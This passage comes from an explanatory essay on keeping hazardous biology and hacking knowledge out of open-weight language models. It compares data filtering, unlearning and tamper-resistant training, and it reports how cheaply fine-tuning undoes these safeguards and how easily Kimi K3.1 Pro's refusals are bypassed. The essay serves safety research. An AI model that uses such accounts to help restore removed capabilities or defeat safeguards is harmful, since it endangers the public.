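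That is one person's experience with software, where agents are strongest, and laboratory work may be different. But the footnote was weak even in 2025, because its argument relied on the assumption that a person who can find the papers can do what they describe. Researchers who have the papers still need supervisors and colleagues. The case for worrying about models is that they help people use information, including information those people could have looked up.

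O'Brien hasn't given up on filtering. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then to fail as models improve.

### Leaving out a book and leaving out a subject

To keep a model from reciting a novel, a developer removes the novel and as many copies as it can find. The model will still learn fragments quoted elsewhere, as happened with Ta-Nehisi Coates's book, but it won't produce the other chapters. To keep out hazardous knowledge, EleutherAI's strong filter had to remove roughly 35 million documents from the pretraining collection, and the model still scored above chance on one of the two tests.

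GPT-2's French is a clearer example of how little training text a model may need. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which happened to contain a few words of French, and the model picked up basic French. Removing French books to keep the model from learning the language would have looked complete but failed. A few stray French sentences teach some French because every sentence follows the same grammar, whereas a few sentences from a novel aren't enough to work out the rest of it. A science is probably somewhere in between. It has general principles that a model can pick up almost anywhere and particular measurements that it can get only from whoever made them, so filtering should work better on the measurements.

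The two ways around a filter, supplying the missing text in the prompt or through further training, also matter much less for copyright. Someone who wants a filtered model to recite a novel has to supply a copy they already have, so the publisher loses nothing new. Someone who supplies scientific papers gets explanations, comparisons and answers to follow-up questions, which the papers alone don't provide. The need to supply the text is therefore nearly a complete defence for a novel, but it protects a laboratory method only to the extent that the papers are hard to find or the model is bad at using them.

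## Whether released weights can be made to resist retraining

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can still try to teach it what the filter left out, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail much sooner than filtering does. Several research groups have therefore tried to build models that stay safe even when retrained. Copyright research helps less here than with unlearning or measurement, because publishers seldom need such models.

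### Why publishers seldom face this

A takedown request normally goes to a company that runs the model itself, so users can't change the weights, and the company can fix a leaky filter for everyone at once. A developer that publishes the weights loses both of these advantages.

Publishers sometimes have this problem too. Meta can't remove *Harry Potter* from the copies of Llama 3.1 70B that people have downloaded. But few people would retrain a model to read a book they could buy in paperback, and the publisher can sue anyone who sells the result.

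Neither point is much comfort when the knowledge is hazardous. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### A yardstick for resistance

Papers on tamper resistance often report that a safeguard withstood a certain number of training steps. It is hard to know what to make of such a number, since 500 steps might be a serious obstacle or a few minutes' work. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, suggest a better comparison. Ideally, they say, retraining should bring back no more in the unlearned model than it would teach a model that never had the material. Dividing one cost by the other gives a usable yardstick:

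*R* = (cost of restoring the ability in the protected model) / (cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it)

If *R* is well below 1, the weights still hold something that saves an attacker work. If *R* is about 1, the safeguard works as well as if the model had never learned the hazardous knowledge. A value above 1 would mean that the model is harder to train on that knowledge than one that never learned it, which is the goal of some of the methods below.

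The costs should include collecting suitable text as well as computing and labour. The table uses invented numbers to show why.

| | Collecting text | Computing and labour | Total | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never had the ability | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 | 1 |
| Safeguard A, which fails only with specialist text | $100,000 | $2,000 | $102,000 | 0.93 |
| Safeguard B, which fails even with ordinary text | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0.02 |

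Both safeguards would score 0.2 if only computing and labour were counted. Safeguard B is far worse in practice, because the attacker can skip obtaining the text, which is the expensive part. Safeguard A looks nearly perfect on total cost only because of that expense, and its *R* drops to 0.2 if someone posts a suitable collection online. It therefore makes sense to report the cost of the text separately from the cost of computing and labour.

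The ratio should also be reported with the actual dollar amounts. If teaching an ignorant model costs $50, a safeguard with an *R* of 1 adds at most $50 of protection. A model that has lost most of its general ability will be hard to teach anything, so a high *R* means little unless the protected model is still about as useful as the comparison model.

### Practising against an attacker

TAR (tampering attack resistance) is the best-known attempt to train resistance directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already been through unlearning. They then repeatedly simulate an attack by retraining the model for a short while, check how much the retrained version has recovered, and adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. In symbols, they look for weights *θ* that minimise

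*λ*<sub>1</sub> × average of *L*<sub>recovery</sub>(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × *L*<sub>general</sub>(*θ*)

attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over several kinds of attack. *L*<sub>recovery</sub> is large when the attack has worked, *L*<sub>general</sub> is large when the model has lost other abilities, and the two *λ*s set their relative weight.

How well the model resists retraining depends heavily on how *L*<sub>recovery</sub> defines success. When the researchers rewarded the model for making large errors on hazardous text after the attack, it learned to do terribly in the first few steps of retraining and then recovered as usual. Rewarding it instead for being uncertain, with its predictions spread evenly over the possible next words, eventually produced resistance that lasted through the whole simulated attack.

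The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly before and after up to 26 kinds of retraining, most of them 500 steps long. The scores after retraining are averages over all the attempts. The last column shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU questions outside the related subjects.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after retraining | TAR, before and after retraining | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
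|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR resisted retraining far better than RMU, but it also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Corrected for guessing with the formula used earlier for WMDP, the biology version's score fell from about 56% to about 40%. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much general knowledge, particularly when users could download a competitor's instead.

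The averages may also overstate how well the safeguard works. If 25 attempts had left the biology score at 34% and one had raised it to 65%, the average would still be 35.2%, but an attacker needs only one successful attempt. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR held up less well against some kinds of retraining that differed from those it was trained to resist.

They also tried TAR on refusals, with much weaker results. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

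### When the test changes

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity towards random noise when it reads harmful requests. Their developers had claimed that RepNoise would keep a model refusing more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 examples, and that the version of TAR examined would resist up to 5,000 steps of retraining.

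Qi and colleagues tested the models that the two teams had released, using the general kind of attack each team said its model could withstand. Small changes in how they ran the tests led to drastically different results, and in some cases the protection largely disappeared. Results also varied between runs of nominally identical tests, so a single good result could be luck. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of retraining steps.

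None of this shows that the original teams misreported their results. RepNoise's published figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues measured. But a claim that a model "resists retraining" covers an enormous number of possible attacks, and a team that designs a defence will naturally test it against the ones it has thought of.

Qi and colleagues also compare safeguards to safes. They point out that a rating such as TL-15 specifies the burglar's tools as well as how long the safe should resist them, which is 15 minutes. They want developers to be equally specific about the attacks a safeguard can withstand.

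They also separate two purposes a safeguard might serve. It could keep ordinary users from accidentally removing the protection while adapting a model to a harmless task, or it could stop a determined attacker, which is what they tested. A method that fails against determined attackers could still be useful for preventing accidental removal, and they accept that TAR and RepNoise may make retraining harder for some attackers.

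Nicholas Carlini, whose work on memorization appears throughout the copyright debate, co-wrote the paper. In copyright research, one failed attempt to extract text is weak evidence that other attempts would fail, and the same seems to be true of failed attempts to retrain a model.

### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues studied why unlearned material comes back so easily. They used a small image classifier because, they argue, it is too unclear what a model should have forgotten when the target is hazardous knowledge. For images, they could train a second classifier without the pictures to be forgotten and use it as the gold standard.

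The main experiment tested whether unlearning methods could make a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A classifier trained without those pictures recognised just under half of them. Several methods brought the original classifier's accuracy down to about that level, which suggested they had worked. But when the researchers trained it further on only the pictures it was supposed to keep, its accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The same training did not change the accuracy of the classifier that had never seen them.

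The experiment had to use unusual pictures because a classifier that has seen plenty of other aeroplanes recognises a typical one whether or not it was in the training data, which leaves no difference to measure. Similarly, a model trained on the rest of a science could probably get much of the omitted material right.

The methods that failed had barely changed the weights. In general, the further a method moved the weights from their original values, the less came back. One of the new methods in the paper therefore makes distance part of the goal. If *θ*<sub>0</sub> stands for the original weights, it looks for new weights *θ* that minimise

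*L*<sub>keep</sub>(*θ*) − *λ*‖*θ* − *θ*<sub>0</sub>‖

The first term is the error on the pictures to be kept, the double bars denote distance, and *λ* sets how much the distance counts. A simpler method adds random noise to every weight and then trains the model again on the pictures to be kept. Both methods made the models resist relearning much better than earlier methods did. TAR, which the researchers adapted for the same classifiers, added no resistance.

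Siddiqui and colleagues found that the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. This drop in accuracy could be worse in a language model. Retraining on everything worth keeping takes little compute for about 50,000 small pictures, but a language model could require trillions of words. A later paper, *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), takes a related approach, repeatedly blending a model's weights with random ones.

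A large distance can't guarantee removal either. The October 2026 challenge to filtering describes a two-weight model whose output depends only on the product of its weights. Moving them from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) covers a distance of about 3.1 but doesn't change what the model can do. A small distance seems to be a good warning sign, but a large one doesn't establish removal without other evidence.

### Building a part that comes out

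The third approach is to train a model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in one part of the network, then delete that part before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project by Anthropic and its fellowship programme, does this during pretraining. The method sets aside a small share of the weights in each layer as the removable part, and the training rule for each piece of text depends on how a classifier has labelled it.

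| Text | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as other material | Only the rest of the network, with the removable part switched off |
| Not labelled with confidence | Both parts |

At the end, every weight in the removable part is set to zero. The model should lose little beyond what that part stored, because the rest of the network has been trained to work without it.

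The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. The whole network learns from a document that a filter misses, whereas with this method a missed document still mostly changes the removable part, apparently because related knowledge has already collected there. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Even a few missed Spanish stories noticeably weakened filtering, but they had much less effect on this method. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This trend is encouraging, but it covers only very small models.

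They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For a given level of other knowledge, their method removed more biology than either of two data filters, one that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Learning the other subjects took about 6% more computation.

This study reports the figures needed for the yardstick, at least in terms of training text. It measured how much biology text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model is the closest to one that never had the knowledge, so it can serve as the comparison.

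| Method | Biology text needed (tokens) | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Filter that dropped only biology | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Removable part | 92 million | 1.0 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 1 (the comparison) |

By this measure, restoring the knowledge after RMU took much less training than teaching it from scratch, while deleting the removable part of the model worked about as well as never teaching the subject. The comparison is imperfect because the strictly filtered model also lacked training in chemistry and medicine, which may have made biology harder for it to learn. Predicting encyclopedia articles also differs from helping in a laboratory. Still, few other results distinguish removal from suppression this clearly.

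The drawback is that the developer has to choose the subject before pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to do something similar with finished models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen 3.5, one of the three models they used, has 256 experts in each layer and sends each token to eight of them.

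REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from those the model relies on more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and the model processes ordinary text without them. The training also teaches the router to separate the two kinds of text. The developer can then give trusted users the full model and publish a version without the new experts.

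Deleting the experts removed only part of the knowledge. Qwen's score on WMDP biology fell from 83.2% to 62.9%, and a round of RMU on the remaining weights then lowered it to 32.4%. Putting the experts back raised it to 80.8%, so they did hold much of the knowledge. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell 5.2 points from the original Qwen's 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects. The paper reports a loss of less than 3 points because it compares the model with and without its new experts.

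The most quoted result, given in the abstract, is that the biology score rose only to 42.8% after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary text. In that test, the researchers fine-tuned the full model with the new experts still in place and deleted them afterwards. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public version can't, because it doesn't include those experts. The paper also reports what happened when the fine-tuning came after the deletion, which is closer to what a published model would face.

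| WMDP biology score | Qwen 3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After REX | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| After REX, fine-tuned before the experts came out | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| After REX, fine-tuned after the experts came out | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| After RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

By the guessing formula, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of questions that the published form of Qwen could answer without guessing from about 10% to about 51%, compared with 78% for the original. The researchers had removed life-science material from the fine-tuning text, and the same training raised the original model's score by less than a point. Most of the recovered knowledge was therefore probably already in the remaining weights before fine-tuning.

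REX still beat RMU alone by about 16 points in all three models. But these tests used ordinary text, as an innocent user might, and someone trying to restore the knowledge would presumably have more success. There was also no version of these models that had never learned the subject, so *R* cannot be calculated for them.

### What nobody has solved

Casper and 21 colleagues from universities, companies and government list tamper resistance among 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Defenders often report that their methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples or more. When other people test safeguards added after pretraining, the best result the group knows of is resistance to several hundred steps of retraining. Methods that hold out longer tend to seriously damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

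The group's suggestions include practising against a wider range of attacks and starting during pretraining. It also thinks some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply enough with any method applied after pretraining.

Even a safeguard that withstood thousands of steps of retraining might not help much, because that much retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The remaining barrier is the difficulty of getting suitable text. EleutherAI also hoped this would hinder retraining, but says it is unclear how much of an obstacle it is.

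Resistance to retraining also doesn't stop people from putting the missing papers in the prompt. To the group's knowledge, nobody had directly tested in large models whether lacking knowledge of a field makes a model worse at finding and using such papers. Nor had anyone found a safeguard that survives retraining and prevents people from supplying the papers this way.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by holding back part of the model and running it on their own servers. But so far attackers have easily reconstructed small missing parts, and constant communication with the server slows the model down. The group sees this as a possible step before a full release, and a partly withheld model isn't really open-weight.

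Testing is the one area where developers could do much better right away. When the group published its list in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight release it knew of whose developer had reported testing the model before release by retraining it for harmful purposes. For the others, the public had safety scores for the model as released, but no measurement of how long those scores would last once somebody changed the weights.

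## Whether biology and hacking can be separated from the skills around them

A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has to decide where that knowledge ends, whereas a book named in a publisher's takedown request has clear boundaries. Two pieces of work from October 2026 give some of the most direct evidence on how cleanly such knowledge can be removed. In one, researchers trained biological models without any viral proteins. In the other, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security material from the later training of a large coding model and reported how well the model could still hack.

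### Models that read proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on a huge collection of these strings by learning to fill in hidden letters. In doing so, it learns patterns left by evolution, such as which parts of a chain touch when the protein folds and which changes would stop the protein from working.

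These models differ from chatbots in ways that matter for containment. They aren't trained on natural language, so they can't explain a method or answer a question. They are useful only to someone who already knows how to use predictions about proteins. They are also much smaller than leading chatbots, and developers usually publish the weights.

The biggest difference is in the training data. Public databases record which organism each protein came from, so a developer can use those labels to remove every viral entry. EleutherAI had to guess from a document's vocabulary whether it was about hazardous biology.

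The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two open-weight biological models, left viral material out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how well this kind of filtering works and how long it lasts in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained a popular design called ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without filters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and any closely related proteins from other organisms, or 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

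### What the models lost and kept

The basic test was filling in hidden letters. The usual score is the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right letter. If filtering raises the loss by *d*, it multiplies the typical probability of the right letter by

e<sup>−*d*</sup>

In the models with 650 million weights, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which lowered the typical probability by about 15%. The narrowest filter raised the loss by 0.102, which lowered the probability by about 10%. On all other proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, which changed the probability by less than 1%.

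The researchers also checked whether the models could rank mutations by effect in the same order as laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A third test measured how well the models could identify which distant parts of a protein touch. The table shows how much filtering lowered the scores on viral proteins. The last column gives the dollar cost of the computing needed to restore the letter-filling ability, at the rate Maiwald and colleagues use.

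| Weights in the model | Ranking of mutations | Predicting contacts | Computing cost of restoring letter-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No clear change | 1.6 points | About $1 |
| 650 million | 0.07 | 1.7 points | About $14 |
| 3 billion | 0.12 | 2.8 points | $47 to $79 |

Filtering had more effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found with medical text. This is because unfiltered models improve faster on viral proteins as they grow than filtered ones do. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at ranking viral mutations, though the plausible range is 13% to 60%. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

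The models also didn't learn about one group of viruses from data on another. Leaving only some viral families out of the training data lowered performance mainly on those families. Viral proteins are like books in this respect, since a model that never saw one novel can still recite another.

The averages hide a lot of variation between viral families, however. Retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in letter-filling, and in some other families the ranking of mutations hardly changed. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so its performance there had more room to fall. ESM-2 is fairly weak on viral proteins for a model of its kind, and filtering might reduce a stronger model's performance more. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, which makes the comparison between sizes less certain.

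Even a filter that cleanly separates organisms doesn't separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. Vaccine designers also need predictions about viral proteins, and the filter denies these to them as well as to attackers. The tests also don't measure danger, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects scores like these to the harm someone could do with the model.

### Eighty dollars

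Excluding the proteins weakened the models selectively, but further training on those proteins restored almost everything the models had lost. This retraining cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model, and slightly worsened performance on other proteins.

A filtered model scores 1 by definition on *R*, the measure from the discussion of retraining, but here its protection would cost at most $80 to overcome.

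Undoing EleutherAI's filter doesn't cost much more in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's retraining runs costs about $50 if a suitable collection of text is already available. EleutherAI hoped that assembling the collection would be the hard part, but for proteins it mostly isn't, because the relevant sequences are in the public domain.

The cost of retraining rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Between their two largest models, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If that trend continued, retraining a model 100 times the size of their largest would cost several thousand dollars, which a small laboratory could still afford.

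They conclude that developers may also need to control who can get the models, or the data needed to retrain them. Their finding that models need data from a viral family to become good at tasks involving that family gives some support to controlling data. This would work best for sequences that nobody has published yet, since a public database is about as hard to withdraw as released model weights.

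### Finding a flaw to fix it, and finding it to use it

Software has no label like an organism's name that could be used to sort hazardous knowledge from the rest. If a theatre lets customers download tickets from a web address that ends in the booking number, a programmer reviewing the site might try a different number and get a stranger's ticket. She would then add a check so that customers can download only their own. A thief could use the same reasoning and the same test to steal tickets.

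Almost all the skill in attacking or defending software is in finding its flaws, which both require. Attackers and defenders have to understand what the program is supposed to do, notice an assumption its author made, and test whether it holds. Programmers do the same when they hunt for ordinary bugs, so a model that gets better at debugging will probably get better at finding security flaws.

The work of attackers and defenders diverges after a flaw is discovered, though not completely. An attacker needs an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw, and writing one for well-protected software is specialised work. Security teams write exploits too, because they may have hundreds of reported flaws to deal with and need to know which ones could do serious damage. They also use exploits to check whether a repair has worked.

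China's draft export rules from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software but only restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A government can at least ask what a product is for, but that doesn't help a developer decide which training examples to delete when the same example teaches both uses.

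Long attacks depend even more on general skills. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the security firm Irregular's tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them. K3 solved none of the harder tasks, which involve open-ended research on real software.

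Irregular thinks the best closed models are still ahead more because of their reliability than their knowledge of security. They are better at keeping track of a long operation, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a result. People who pay for coding assistants want these same skills. If Irregular is right, a developer could remove every security manual from the training data and still leave the most important part of a model's hacking ability intact.

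### Where Kimi K3 stood in July

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the best independent baseline for Moonshot's later work. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published it a week after Moonshot launched the model.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a full exploit. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this area a month earlier. The leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on about 20 of the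 41 flaws.

The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it initial access.

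K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The two institutes had switched off the safeguards on the US models to measure the models' full ability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions.

### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, in late October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once, in which the model practises tasks and earns a reward for completing them. The model's score on the company's own test of long coding jobs rose from 56% to 61%.

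Its ability to exploit software rose too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of Moonshot's response. Moonshot traced the increase to security content mixed into the general data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version with both left in, for comparison.

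The comparison used an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux operating system. A model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to reach the stage that K3 never reached on ExploitBench, and it can run any code. Constantin (2026) reports four of the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
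|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by about 57 points, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, a sixth of that gain. Percentage points can understate a change near the top of a scale, so the odds of success are also useful. K3 solved one task for every two it failed. Without the removal, the new model solved 9.5 tasks for every one it failed, and the released version solved 4.3. Training therefore multiplied the odds by about 19, and the removal then cut them by slightly more than half.

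Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That seems generous, since the reinforcement learning included security tasks. But most of the improvement remained even after Moonshot had removed this direct practice, which makes the result more telling. General coding skill is the obvious explanation. Another is that K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so removing material from the later training couldn't take away what K3 had already learned about security.

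The numbers may also be less reliable than they look. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). The test could have been larger, with some multiple of 21 tasks, but if it had only 21, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks. The 95% margin of error on a score of 81% would then be about 17 points either way, and chance could easily produce a two-task difference. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

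We can't convert the 81% into a score on the government tests either. K3 achieved full control on a third of Moonshot's tasks and on none of the 41 in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test is evidently much easier, at least for that model. K3.1 Pro could therefore score high on Moonshot's test and still trail the best closed models on ExploitBench. The removal could also have a different effect on harder targets, even if it lowers the score on Moonshot's test only slightly.

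These results are quite different from those for viral proteins, and the difference between biology and hacking is probably only part of the reason. A viral protein's sequence is specific data, and a model that hasn't seen it has little else to go on. Exploiting a program takes some specific knowledge and a lot of general problem-solving skill. A chatbot that helps someone troubleshoot a laboratory procedure also draws on general skill, so parts of biology may be as hard to remove as hacking. The protein experiments can't show whether this is true, because their models don't do any troubleshooting.

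### Staying behind the frontier

Moonshot defends the release by saying that it aims not to publish weights with greater cyber ability than the best existing model, open or closed. Maier reports that the company claims K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that cyber ability should spread gradually, and that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

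The argument about defenders is serious, and it is stronger for software than for biology. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can fix it and send the fix to every customer within days, but nobody can do that for a weakness in the human immune system. Even with software, customers have to install the fix, and an attacker with the same model can look for those who haven't.

Maier objects mainly that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download, and that outsiders can't check a comparison with closed models on a private test. He still welcomes the published with-and-without comparison, which he calls rare, and suggests asking other developers for the same.

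The principle itself also has two problems. First, it limits how an open model ranks against closed models, but not how much damage it could do, so if closed models get much better at hacking, the principle permits open models to follow a few months later. Second, the gap may already be narrowing on some long tasks. Closed models first completed one of Irregular's attack scenarios in early 2026, and K3, released that July, has since completed it too.

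The other problem is that an open model may still offer attackers something new even if it only matches what closed models could do three months ago, because the company running a closed model can filter requests and suspend accounts.

Another AI company, Thinking Machines, applies a stricter standard. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes staying behind the dangerous frontier as important but not enough, and proposes widening access in stages as the evidence allows. When the company assessed its own Inkling models, which are also behind the frontier, it asked whether publishing them would add to the risk from existing open-weight models. By that standard, the most relevant comparison for K3.1 Pro would be DeepSeek's model, which did slightly better on Moonshot's test. That helps Moonshot's case, although a single task might account for the difference.

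### Since the weights came out

Moonshot had promised to release the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were available for download.

问舟 (2026) of the Chinese news site IT Home reports that K3.1 Pro has since ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' long tasks. It did particularly well at running commands without errors, where K3 had been below average. Irregular thought K3 lacked this kind of reliability, and the removal evidently didn't prevent K3.1 Pro from improving at it.

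*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused nearly all harmful requests made directly, but its refusals were easy to get around. This finding is about the model's refusals, whereas Moonshot's removal was meant to change what the model can do.

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking ability, or of how much retraining it would take to undo the reduction. The model's size gives some protection that the protein models don't have. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, so retraining it requires far more equipment than most people can get. This also makes it harder to test whether the reduction lasts. Moonshot is better placed than almost anyone to run that test, because it has the equipment, the material it removed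 and a version of the model trained on that material.
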